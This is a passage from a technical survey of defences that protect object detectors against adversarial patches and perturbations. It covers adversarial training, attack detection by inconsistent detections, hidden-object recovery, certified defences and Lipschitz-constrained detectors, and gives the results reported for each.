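| Random half of the sub-patches, and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Half with the largest gradients, and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone gave no protection, even against AdvPatch. Training on both noise and square patches protected much better against AdvPatch than noise alone, but worse against clothing. Using a random half of the sub-patches worked better than noise alone against AdvCaT, but not against AdvTexture. Choosing sub-patches by their gradients was the only method that worked better than noise alone against both kinds of clothing.

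The exact size of those gains is uncertain. For the same PBCAT detector, the paper gives 60.2% against AdvTexture in some tables and 63.3% in others. The score also depends heavily on the training settings. It was 43.7% when training kept 30% of the sub-patches, 19.0% when it kept 70%, 50.8% with 16 larger sub-patches and 20.4% with single pixels. The default settings had the best AdvTexture score in each comparison, and the comparisons used the same attack as the main results, so 60.2% may somewhat overstate the detector's robustness.

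No version of PBCAT was trained with an ordinary backbone, so the contribution of its robust backbone is unknown. The closest comparison is between the two noise-trained detectors in the first table. The one with a robust backbone scored 29.1 points higher against AdvTexture but only 1.5 points higher against AdvPatch. Their training methods also differed, so the backbone may not account for the whole gap.

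Li and colleagues consider a robust backbone necessary, and left out YOLO detectors because no such backbone was available for them. For noise training, Zhang, Chang and colleagues addressed this by giving YOLOv8 a ResNet-50 backbone. Its clean AP50 on INRIA was only 66.3%, so the substitution may substantially reduce accuracy on clean images.

### Other detectors and objects

PBCAT's benefits were less even on two other detectors, for which Li and colleagues halved the patch limit to 32 levels.

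| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, noise only | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, noise only | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

An attacker who chooses the more effective clothing pattern leaves FCOS at 26.0% and DN-DETR at 16.8%. Against AdvPatch, PBCAT improved FCOS by only 4.1 points over ordinary training. The improvement over noise training was larger, at 28.1 points, because noise training had made FCOS much worse.

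Li and colleagues also attacked all 80 COCO classes with small patches fitted to each image, covering 1% to 5% of each box. Faster R-CNN reached an AP50 of 37.8% with PBCAT, compared with 30.7% with noise training. FCOS and DN-DETR gained only about one point each.

### Printed and less restricted clothing

The evidence on printed clothing is limited. Li and colleagues tested a PBCAT-trained detector on four videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, indoors and outdoors. They report that it detected the wearers in most frames, but give no AP or success rate.

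Videos like these are also a weak test. Zhang, Chang and colleagues used 12 videos of the same two kinds of clothing, both designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN. Noise training alone scored 99.0% against AdvTexture and 100% against AdvCaT, which leaves almost no room for PBCAT to do better. Clothes printed to defeat a PBCAT detector would be a much more informative test.

Digital tests can rank defences wrongly. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Jedi had the highest AP of nine defences against the rendered version of one set of clothes, but came fifth against the printed version. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing weakens an attack, which is reasonable only when testing one defence against one attack.

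A more serious gap is that Li and colleagues didn't test PBCAT against an unrestricted clothing texture optimised for it. The patterns they chose restrict the attacker, because AdvTexture has to repeat across the fabric and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage. The noise-trained Faster R-CNN scored 30.5% and 39.6% against these patterns, but only 6.0% against the unrestricted texture that Zhang and colleagues optimised for it. PBCAT might also do much worse against such a texture. Li and colleagues' tests also predate newer attacks such as *AdvTiles*.

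As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of PBCAT or an attack designed specifically to defeat it. Li and colleagues found that patches made on one PBCAT detector did less damage to the other two than patches made directly on those detectors. This is mild evidence against gradient masking, which often makes transferred attacks stronger than direct ones.

### Noise training with a wavelet filter

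The closest competing method from 2026 is Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which Zhang, Chang and colleagues combine with a noise-trained detector. ASD uses a wavelet transform to measure how strongly neighbouring areas differ at several scales, and blurs the places where the difference exceeds a threshold. It then runs the detector on several versions of the image and merges the boxes with NMS.

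Under attacks that took the filter into account, the combination scored 88.0% against AdvPatch, 70.1% against AdvTexture and 54.6% against AdvCaT. The study didn't test PBCAT, but the noise-trained detector scored almost the same in both papers, so a rough comparison is fair. ASD does better than PBCAT against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, and about as well against AdvCaT. However, ASD makes detection about 2.5 times slower, whereas PBCAT doesn't slow it.

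The theoretical case for ASD has a gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pattern with wavelet values small enough to escape the filter must also be faint, so noise training will cover it. Their proof shows only the reverse, that faint noise produces small wavelet values. A large area of plain colour also produces small values, except at its edges, even if it changes the pixels a lot. Exploiting this gap may be difficult, since the three adaptive versions of AdvPatch they tried left AP at 88.0% or more. However, an attacker who can colour a whole garment has more area to work with.

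## Spotting attacks by inconsistent detections

Detecting an attack is a more modest aim than recovering the correct output from an attacked image, which is what patch removal and adversarial training try to do. An attack often changes one output of a vision system but not the others, which makes the detected scene implausible. For example, a "pedestrian" might keep pace with motorway traffic, or a speed limit sign might appear at a zebra crossing.

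An alarm doesn't correct the detection. If a check flags a detected pedestrian as suspicious, the object could still be a person, a lorry or nothing at all. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) recommend sending the alarm to the car's planning software as a warning, not as an instruction to ignore the object, because the alarm may be false.

### Objects that don't fit the scene

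Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, introduced SCEME, which checks whether each object belongs in its surroundings. It works on the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes as likely objects. Small recurrent networks pass information between every pair of regions, and between each region and the whole scene. SCEME then describes each region by a context profile

$$x=[r,\gamma_{u1},\gamma_{u2},\gamma_{r1},\gamma_{r2}]$$

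where $r$ holds the region's own features and the four γ vectors record how information from elsewhere changed them.

SCEME trains a separate autoencoder for each class to reconstruct the profiles of clean objects in that class. If an attack makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, SCEME passes the sign's profile to the speed limit autoencoder, which reconstructs it badly because it wasn't trained on similar profiles. SCEME flags an attack when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. It also has an autoencoder for the background, so it can detect attacks that hide objects.

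The defender sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate on clean regions. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 attacked stop signs that SCEME caught at each rate.

| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME | 54 | 67 | 74 | 89 | 93 |
| SCEME using only $r$ | 33 | 52 | 64 | 83 | 91 |

The explicit context helps most when false alarms must be rare. When more false alarms are acceptable, the region's own features account for nearly all of the attack-detection performance, although these features already contain some information about the surroundings.

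The false alarm rates are per region, and an image has many regions. With 20 clean regions per image and a 1% rate, about 18% of clean images would raise at least one alarm if the errors were independent. Errors on overlapping regions probably coincide, so the real figure should be lower, but it would still be well above 1%.

### Two models that disagree

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares an object detector with a segmentation model that outlines each object. Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes have a sufficient IoU, for example 0.5. If the detector finds $n_{\text{det}}$ objects, the segmentation model finds $n_{\text{seg}}$ and $m$ of them match, the consistency score works out as

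$$C=\frac{2m}{n_{\text{det}}+n_{\text{seg}}}$$

An image counts as attacked if its score is below the threshold. The paper lets the user choose the threshold, and shows that 0.75 causes false alarms while 0.2 misses attacks.

The paper's main result is an AUC of 99.9% for the best pairs of models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so it summarises performance across all thresholds. The paper also reports a detection rate of 99.9% for one of the best pairs, but omits the false alarm rate at that threshold, so the detection rate is hard to judge. The attacks were strong, with 40 PGD steps at 16/255, and weaker noise was harder to detect.

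Surprisingly, the best pairs for spotting attacks were models with similar architectures. Noise made to attack Faster R-CNN also disrupted Mask R-CNN, but the two models falsely detected different objects in different places. With dissimilar models, the second model often kept working and the scores were less distinctive.

An attacker who knows about the check can add a term to the loss that rewards agreement between the two models. In one test, this raised the average score from 0.34, for an attack that only fooled both models, to 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images. The AUC was still 0.95 with the agreement term weighted heavily. However, the term compared predictions before NMS, while the check compares final boxes, so a loss closer to the real check might do better.

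An attack that hides one important object is a bigger worry than noise that wrecks every detection, because a whole-image score works well against the noise but can easily miss the hidden object. Suppose a street has ten objects and the attacker hides one car from the detector only. The score is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. In a road test, a printed stop sign fooled the detector at 20 and 25 metres. The system raised an alert, but the test car only logged it.

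### Tracks that move implausibly

PercepGuard, by Man and colleagues, checks whether an object's movement matches its detected class. A tracker links the object's boxes from frame to frame, and a recurrent network predicts the class from the positions and sizes of those boxes alone. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. This rule needs no tuned threshold, and about five frames are enough.

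On real driving videos, PercepGuard falsely flagged 5% of clean tracks. It caught over 99% of attacks that caused cars to be labelled as people when the attacker ignored the defence. The next table covers attackers who also tried to make the boxes move like a person's. The version with speeds uses the camera car's speed and the object's speed relative to it.

| Attack | PercepGuard's inputs | Detection rate (%) |
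|---|---|---|
| Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | Boxes, real videos | 85.7 |
| Same patch | Boxes and speeds, simulation | 99.4 |
| Patch, plus false data from the speed sensor | Boxes and speeds, simulation | 85.3 |
| Patch, plus false speed and laser-scanner data | Boxes and speeds, simulation | 72.7 |
| Pattern over most of the scene | Boxes, real videos | 42.4 |
| Same pattern | Boxes and speeds, simulation | 96.9 |

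Speed should help expose attacks, since a box with a pedestrian's shape is suspicious if it moves at 30 miles per hour. But the results with and without speeds use different datasets, so some of the gain may come from the simulator.

PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks in road tests where a monitor or projector showed images on the back of a vehicle. Both misses happened at 2 miles per hour, a believable speed for a pedestrian.

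Other groups had less success with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 attacked sequences and measured an F1 score of 0.781 (F1 combines precision and recall). In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), it flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. That attack shifted boxes slightly to corrupt the predicted path without changing the class, so there was no wrong label for PercepGuard to detect. PercepGuard also can't detect attacks that hide an object, because a hidden object has no track to check.

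*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later method by an overlapping team, reportedly forces adaptive attackers to use perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking.

### Why a 1% false alarm rate is too high

Attacks are presumably very rare on real roads, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is attacked and a check has a false alarm rate of 1% per frame. In 100,000 frames it raises about 1,000 false alarms and, at best, one real one. If it detects 74% of attacks, as SCEME did for stop signs at that rate, the probability that a given alarm is real is

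$$\frac{0.00001\times 0.74}{0.00001\times 0.74+0.99999\times 0.01}\approx 0.07\%$$

At 30 frames per second, those 1,000 false alarms would occur in under an hour, about one every three seconds. A car that braked for each of them would be far more dangerous than the attack. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the strictest setting in the SCEME test, there would be about 185 false alarms for each attack caught.

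Requiring several alarms in a row would remove isolated errors. It would help less with unusual but genuine scenes, such as a car on a trailer, that look wrong in every frame. PercepGuard already combines several frames, but with a false alarm rate of 5% per track, it would still raise about one false alarm for every 20 objects it follows.

### False scenes that make sense

The detection rates above also depend on the attacker leaving the scene inconsistent. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack on SCEME that avoids this inconsistency. It first perturbs the image until the detector gives the wrong label. It then adjusts the context profiles, without changing the image, until the autoencoders reconstruct them well. Finally, it perturbs the image again so that the detector produces both the wrong label and the adjusted profiles.

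In one example, the attack made the detector label a parked car as a television and part of the car park as a table, since a table makes a television more plausible. In another, it made the detector label a car as a bicycle and detect a person on top of it.

The table gives the percentage of attacks on PASCAL VOC that succeeded, with SCEME's threshold set to flag 10% of clean images. The values in the last two columns are the share of attacks that fooled the detector multiplied by the share of those that SCEME did not flag.

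| Attacker's aim | Fools detector, ordinary attack | Fools detector, ADC | Fools both, ordinary attack | Fools both, ADC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 97.0 | 88.6 | 19.3 | 80.2 |
| Hidden object | 98.6 | 98.6 | 29.7 | 86.0 |
| Invented object | 90.5 | 68.2 | 39.5 | 65.7 |

The extra goal makes the detector only somewhat harder to fool. A threshold with fewer false alarms would presumably let even more attacks through. The attacker also doesn't need SCEME's parameters, because perturbations made on a separately trained copy worked about as well.

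ADC succeeded less often in images with many objects, because all of them have to be consistent with the false detection. When Yin and colleagues confined the noise to the target object, the share of mislabelling attacks that fooled the detector fell to 66.7%, although 88.7% of the attacks that fooled it still evaded SCEME. All of the noise was digital, and a printed version would be harder to make.

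Attackers can also make false detections consistent over time. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes a drone's tracker shrink its box around the person carrying it, so the drone flies closer to compensate. They designed the false boxes to change smoothly enough to pass spatiotemporal consistency checks.

An attacker who makes a detector label a car as a pedestrian would pass all three kinds of check only if the setting were believable, the segmentation model's output showed the same false pedestrian, and the boxes moved at walking pace. One perturbation would have to do all this in every frame, which is probably much harder than evading one check, but there is little evidence. Man and colleagues fed sequences of SCEME's profiles into PercepGuard's network and caught 98% of attacks with 3% false alarms, but they didn't report an adaptive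 attack on the combination. *AD$^2$* (2026) similarly trains one classifier on both successive frames and the overlapping views of several cameras.

Combining checks also involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. If any one of three checks can raise the alarm, their false alarms add up, but if all three must agree, the attacker only has to evade one. Checks that all use the same camera share a weakness that an independent speed sensor doesn't have.

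### Recovering the missing object

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, try to recover hidden objects instead of only raising an alarm. AdROD uses hypernetworks, which are networks that output the parameters of another network. From a fresh random vector, they generate a small change to the weights Θ of a layer in an ordinary YOLO detector:

$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA$$

Because $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, AdROD needs about 10 million parameters instead of the 635 million a standard hypernetwork would need. Repeating the process with new random vectors gives up to ten slightly different detectors. Each random vector also shuffles the pixels within each 4 by 4 block of the image, in a different order for each detector. A patch that fools the original detector is therefore unlikely to fool all the others. Training uses only clean images.

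Varying the weights and shuffling the pixels worked better together than separately against a digital patch on stop signs. The attack success rate was 72.8% without a defence, 61.3% with varied weights, 49.8% with shuffled pixels and 19.5% with both.

The first mode, AdROD-I, runs all ten detectors on every frame. Accepting every box would add many false ones, so it keeps the confident boxes and a few doubtful ones where the detectors disagree most. Disagreement suggests that a patch has fooled some detectors.

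The second mode, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II runs the generated detectors one at a time until one of them finds it. This largely avoids the base-rate problem, because a false trigger leads to some extra computation rather than an emergency stop.

### Stop signs on the road and in simulation

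Wu and colleagues put a printed patch on a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres. The undefended detector missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole drive, the attack succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames with the AdROD-I defence and 5.8% with AdROD-II.

The results were weaker in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, which used a wider camera view and a car travelling at 20 km/h. Without a defence, two versions of the patch succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames. AdROD-I reduced this to 31% and 22%, and AdROD-II to about 34% for both. These results are probably the better guide to performance on an unfamiliar camera.

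However, a car doesn't need to detect the sign in every frame. In simulated driving, the car began to brake after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h, while the undefended car did worse as speed rose. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed none, but AdROD-II occasionally missed one because the car reached the sign before the tracker had enough frames.

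AdROD-I is slow, processing 5.4 frames per second on a small computer designed for vehicles and robots, compared with 66.9 for the undefended detector. AdROD-II runs at about full speed without an attack and averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack. On clean COCO images, AdROD-I slightly lowered precision, from 66.6% to 64.6%, and AP50, from 56.2% to 54.1%. COCO has no video, so this test couldn't include AdROD-II.

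Adversarial training on stop signs protected stop signs slightly better than AdROD-I did in most digital tests, but attacks on cars still succeeded 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 25% to 29% under AdROD-I.

The adaptive tests are less convincing. An attacker who knew everything except the random vectors raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. But when the attacker optimised the patch against ten generated detectors instead of two, success fell to between 15% and 18%, below that of an attacker who knew nothing about AdROD. Extra knowledge should never make an attack worse, so the optimisation was probably too weak to find the best patch.

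AdROD-II never activates if the patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view. It also ignores objects whose boxes shrink before they vanish, because the boxes of receding objects do the same. A pattern that made the sign appear to shrink first, as the FlyTrap umbrella does to a person, might not trigger the defence, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one.

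## Guarantees and bounded sensitivity

All the robustness scores so far come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower any of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a stated property of the output.

A robustness guarantee for a classifier usually covers the label. For a detector, it may ensure that a box with the right label still overlaps the object well, or only that some box touches the object. The guarantee also covers just one kind of attack, such as noise within an ℓ2 budget or a single patch of limited size.

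A certificate applies to one object in one image. Researchers try to prove the property for every labelled object in a test set and report certified recall, the share of objects for which the proof succeeds. An object without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof method may be too conservative.

### Why averaging fails for boxes

Most certificates for large classifiers use randomised smoothing. The defender runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and averages the class scores. *Position* is a paper on the limits of certification, and *Position* (2025) gives the guaranteed radius as

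$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(E_0)-\Phi^{-1}(E_1)\right)$$

where $E_0$ is a lower bound on the top class's average score, $E_1$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.25 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, r is 0.32. No perturbation with a smaller ℓ2 size can change the smoothed classifier's label.

In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) wanted a similar guarantee for box coordinates. Averaging the predictions for noisy copies gives very loose bounds, because a coordinate can lie anywhere in the image. Suppose the average position of a car's left edge is 320 in an image 640 pixels wide. For an attack with ε = σ, the proof only guarantees that the average stays between about 102 and 538, even if every noisy copy gives almost the same answer.

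### Median smoothing

Chiang and colleagues used the median instead. Let $f(x)$ be one box coordinate, $G$ the random noise, and $h_p(x)$ the $p$-quantile of the noisy outputs $f(x+G)$.

For any fixed position $t$, the probability that a noisy output is at most $t$ lies between 0 and 1, just like a class score. An existing theorem on Gaussian smoothing therefore applies to it. For any perturbation δ smaller than ε,

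$$\Phi^{-1}\left(P[f(x+\delta+G)\le t]\right)\ \ge\ \Phi^{-1}\left(P[f(x+G)\le t]\right)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

Now set $t$ to a somewhat higher percentile of the original outputs, $h_{\overline{p}}(x)$, where $\overline{p}=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\varepsilon/\sigma)$. The right-hand side is then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so at least a fraction $p$ of the attacked outputs are at most $t$. The attacked percentile $h_p(x+\delta)$ therefore can't exceed $t$. The same argument gives a lower limit:

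$$h_{\underline{p}}(x)\le h_p(x+\delta)\le h_{\overline{p}}(x),\qquad \underline{p}=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the median, $p$ = 0.5 and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ = 0, so the bounds are the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). If ε = σ, these are the 15.9th and 84.1th percentiles. Suppose the median for the car's left edge is 100, the 15.9th percentile is 96 and the 84.1th is 105. No attack within the budget can move the median outside the range 96 to 105. The range is narrow when the detector's predictions vary little under noise, regardless of the image's width.

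Each of a box's four coordinates has a lower and an upper limit, which makes 16 extreme boxes. Chiang and colleagues compute the IoU of each with the true box and take the lowest. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and each edge of a correctly placed prediction can move 10 pixels either way, the worst case is an 80 by 80 pixel box inside the true one, with an IoU of 0.64. If each edge can move 15 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.49, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

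The label serves as a fifth coordinate and counts as certified only if its two limits are equal.

This method needs the same object to have the same place in every list of outputs, but detectors output boxes in no fixed order and sometimes miss an object. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by label and by location on a 3 by 3 grid, then sort each group by position. A dog detected in only some noisy copies then doesn't shift the entries for cars. They also remove most of the noise from each copy before running an ordinary detector, which they don't retrain.

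### Certified scores and their cost

With σ = 0.25, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's clean AP50 on COCO from 48.7% to 32.0%. Its certified AP50, the minimum guaranteed under any attack within the budget ε = 0.36, was 4.2%. The certified AP50 was 1.5% for Faster R-CNN and 1.7% for Mask R-CNN, although both did slightly better than YOLOv3 before smoothing. Without the noise removal, YOLOv3 had a clean AP50 of 9.5% and a certified AP50 of 0.4%.

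The next table splits the certified score into precision and recall, both in per cent. It covers 500 images and includes only the smoothed detector's most confident boxes.

| ε | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (ordinary scores) | 89.3 | 16.1 |
| 0.10 | 63.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.25 | 41.4 | 10.8 |
| 0.36 | 28.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.50 | 15.8 | 6.8 |

At ε = 0.36, more than half of the objects that the smoothed detector found still had a certificate. Precision fell faster because its calculation includes every extra box that an attack might create. The low certified AP50 therefore reflects possible false boxes as well as lost objects.

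The ℓ2 budget of 0.36 is also tiny. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 416 by 416 colour image, changes each pixel value by about 0.13/255. Many of the earlier tests allow changes of 8/255, and noise that changes every value by that much has an ℓ2 size of about 23.

A smoothed detector may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. When Chiang and colleagues attacked theirs with DAG, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they concluded that their bound is probably loose. But they estimated each gradient from five noisy samples, so a more careful attack might have reduced recall further.

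Each image needs 2,000 passes through the detector, which takes 100 seconds at 50 milliseconds per pass. The percentiles are also estimates from a finite sample, so each limit holds with 99.999% confidence. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) cuts the computation needed for certification almost tenfold by replacing most of the sampling with calculations on class probabilities. The paper tests this only on image classifiers, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to box coordinates.

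### An alarm for hidden objects

A certificate for a small ℓ2 budget gives no useful protection against a patch. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) introduced the first certified defence against patches that hide objects. It pairs an ordinary detector with a second network that marks where objects are, and raises an alert if the second network finds an object where the detector has no box.

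The second network is less accurate than the detector, but a patch can disturb only a limited number of its features because each depends on an area of 33 by 33 pixels. In a 416 by 416 image, a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most 8 of the 48 features in each direction. The network also replaces negative class evidence with zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can at most reduce the affected evidence to zero.

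The proof covers every possible patch position. If enough evidence of the object remains in every case, the attacker can't hide the object from both networks. Either the detector outputs a box that covers part of the object, or DetectorGuard raises an alert.

DetectorGuard's certificate doesn't cover the object's label, and it counts an alert as a successful defence. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system could probably trigger alerts on purpose, for instance with a patch that looks like an object. With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 4.0% of clean VOC images.

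### Blacking out half the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) avoids both the alerts and the second network. It places 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, once with each side blacked out. This takes 120 passes, plus one on the full image.

If a patch covers a pedestrian's legs, one of ObjectSeeker's horizontal lines runs just above the patch, and blacking out everything below that line removes it. If the detector finds the pedestrian's upper body in what remains, it will do so whatever pattern the patch carries. ObjectSeeker doesn't require the patch's position, size or shape because it tries every line.

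On a clean image, running the detector on half-images produces many partial boxes for the same object. ObjectSeeker therefore deletes a half-image box $b_m$ if more than a fraction τ = 0.6 of its area lies inside a full-image box $b$ with the same label. An attacker might exploit this rule by creating a false full-image box that causes ObjectSeeker to delete a correct half-image box.

The proof shows that the false box must then cover part of the object itself. It overlaps $b_m$ by more than $\tau|b_m|$ pixels, where the bars denote area. At most $|b_m\setminus b_{\text{obj}}|$ of those pixels, the part of $b_m$ outside the object's true box $b_{\text{obj}}$, can miss the object. Therefore

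$$\frac{|b\cap b_{\text{obj}}|}{|b_{\text{obj}}|}>\frac{\tau|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b_{\text{obj}}|}{|b_{\text{obj}}|}$$

If the pedestrian's box has an area of 20,000 pixels and $b_m$ has an area of 10,000, of which 1,000 lie outside the pedestrian's box, the right-hand side is (6,000 − 1,000)/20,000, or 25%. Any box that deletes $b_m$ must therefore cover more than 25% of the pedestrian's box. If no box deletes $b_m$, ObjectSeeker merges it with similar boxes into a larger one, which covers at least as much of the pedestrian's box as $b_m$ does.

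An object is certified if, for every allowed patch position, some patch-free half-image gives a box for which the right-hand side exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is zero, so covering any part of the object is enough. The check requires the object's true box, so researchers can use it to measure certified recall on a labelled test set, but a car can't use it to certify a pedestrian it encounters.

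The table gives the certified recall, in per cent, of YOLOR, a one-stage detector, against one square patch covering 1% of the image. The confidence threshold is set so that recall without an attack is 80% on VOC and 60% on COCO.

| Dataset and defence | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch over object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
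| VOC, ObjectSeeker, label also certified | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker, label also certified | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

ObjectSeeker lowers YOLOR's clean AP50 by only 1.0 to 1.4 points when it also certifies labels. Larger patches hardly affect its certified recall as long as they don't touch the object. But an attacker who can put the patch anywhere will put it over the object, and most objects then have no certificate. Many are too small. Xiang and Mittal found that more than 44% of COCO objects are smaller than a 32 by 32 pixel patch, which could cover them completely.

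The certificate also sets a loose standard for location. It measures how much of the object the box covers but not how far the box extends beyond it, so a box around the whole photograph would pass. Xiang and colleagues tried a stricter version that requires an IoU above 0.5. It certified about 50% of objects on VOC and 40% on COCO, but only for patches far from the object. None of these certificates rules out false objects. If the patch is clothing, a patch-free half could also contain no part of the wearer for the detector to find.

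A second patch requires combinations of masks, and the computation needed grows quickly. In a test on 200 VOC images with two patches of half the size, certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object and 5.1% for patches over it. Even with one patch, ObjectSeeker needs eight graphics cards and other optimisations to process 25 images per second.

### Guaranteed and measured scores

Zheng and colleagues included both certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, in their benchmark, in a separate test with few patches. They attacked YOLOv3 with one patch made by the T-SEA method. AP50 for people was 32.2% without a defence, 68.5% with DetectorGuard and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker. PAD, which has no certificate, reached 86.6%, and NutNet reached 87.4%.

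These are all measured scores, including those of the certified defences. A score under one attack is an upper limit on a defence's worst-case performance, because another attack may do more damage, whereas certified recall is a lower limit, because no attack of the stated kind can push recall below it. PAD's 86.6% therefore doesn't show that PAD is safer than ObjectSeeker against an attacker who knows the defence, and comparing that score with ObjectSeeker's certified 18.0% on VOC would be meaningless.

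A box around a pedestrian's head satisfies ObjectSeeker's certificate but overlaps the true box too little to count as correct in AP50. This difference between the measures may partly explain why ObjectSeeker scored lower than PAD.

NutNet looks like the better choice on this evidence for someone who mainly expects ready-made patches. A second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's score by only 0.3 points and PAD's by 6.3, but PAD still scored much higher than ObjectSeeker.

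### Following ranges through the network

Interval bound propagation can certify a detector without random noise or masks. It replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker could reach, such as 112 to 128, and calculates the range of possible outputs from each layer in turn. This gives a guaranteed range for every box coordinate. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) developed a way to turn such ranges into a worst-case IoU, and tested it on runways seen from landing aircraft and on handwritten digits.

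The ranges tend to widen at every layer, so large networks often have bounds too loose to be useful. Nirala and Sarkar (2025) trained and certified a modified YOLOv2 for runways, but on crops of only 128 by 128 pixels. In *LipSSD* (2026), Lébé, Prudent and colleagues review this work and conclude that formal verification doesn't yet work for large detectors and datasets. Smoothing scales better, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), and researchers have also extended it to segmentation.

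### Limiting each layer's sensitivity

Lébé and colleagues don't certify a detector. They build one in which small changes to the image can't grow much on their way through most of the network. A network $g$ is L-Lipschitz if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image and perturbation. The limits of successive layers multiply. If each of 20 layers could double a change, the network could magnify it about a million times, but if every layer has L = 1, the change can't grow at all.

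Their detector, LipSSD, is a version of SSD with this kind of limit. A convolution is a matrix multiplication, and its L is the matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input. Capping only that value would let the others shrink, which weakens the gradients needed for training. LipSSD therefore uses nearly orthogonal convolutions, whose singular values are all close to 1. For most layers, it reshapes the filters into a matrix $M$, scales it down and repeatedly applies

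$$M_{t+1}=\tfrac{3}{2}M_t-\tfrac{1}{2}M_tM_t^{\top}M_t$$

Each step changes a singular value $s$ to $1.5s-0.5s^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. LipSSD also replaces the usual activation function, which discards negative values, with one that keeps every value and sorts them within small groups.

A temperature setting τ, unrelated to ObjectSeeker's threshold, controls the balance between accuracy and robustness. The classification loss becomes

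$$\mathcal{L}^{\tau}=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{CE}(\tau f(x),y)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Suppose the right class scores 1 point more than its only rival. With τ = 10, the loss is almost zero and training has little reason to widen the gap. With τ = 1, the loss is 0.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In a network with limited sensitivity, an attacker needs a larger perturbation to close a wider gap. A low temperature therefore gives more robustness and less clean accuracy.

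LipSSD doesn't constrain the part of the detection head that predicts box coordinates, because nobody knows how well Lipschitz networks can handle regression. Nothing therefore limits how far a box can move. A small change in a score can also push a box below the confidence threshold or change which box NMS keeps. For these reasons, the constraints don't provide a certificate.

### Results on three datasets

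A second version, SLipSSD, multiplies each convolution's output by a scaling factor, which improves accuracy but loosens the limit. The table gives AP50 in per cent under white-box ℓ2 attacks. LARD contains runway images, usually with one small object each.

| Dataset and detector | Clean | Label attack | Box attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (ε = 3), SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
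| VOC, SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| VOC, LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
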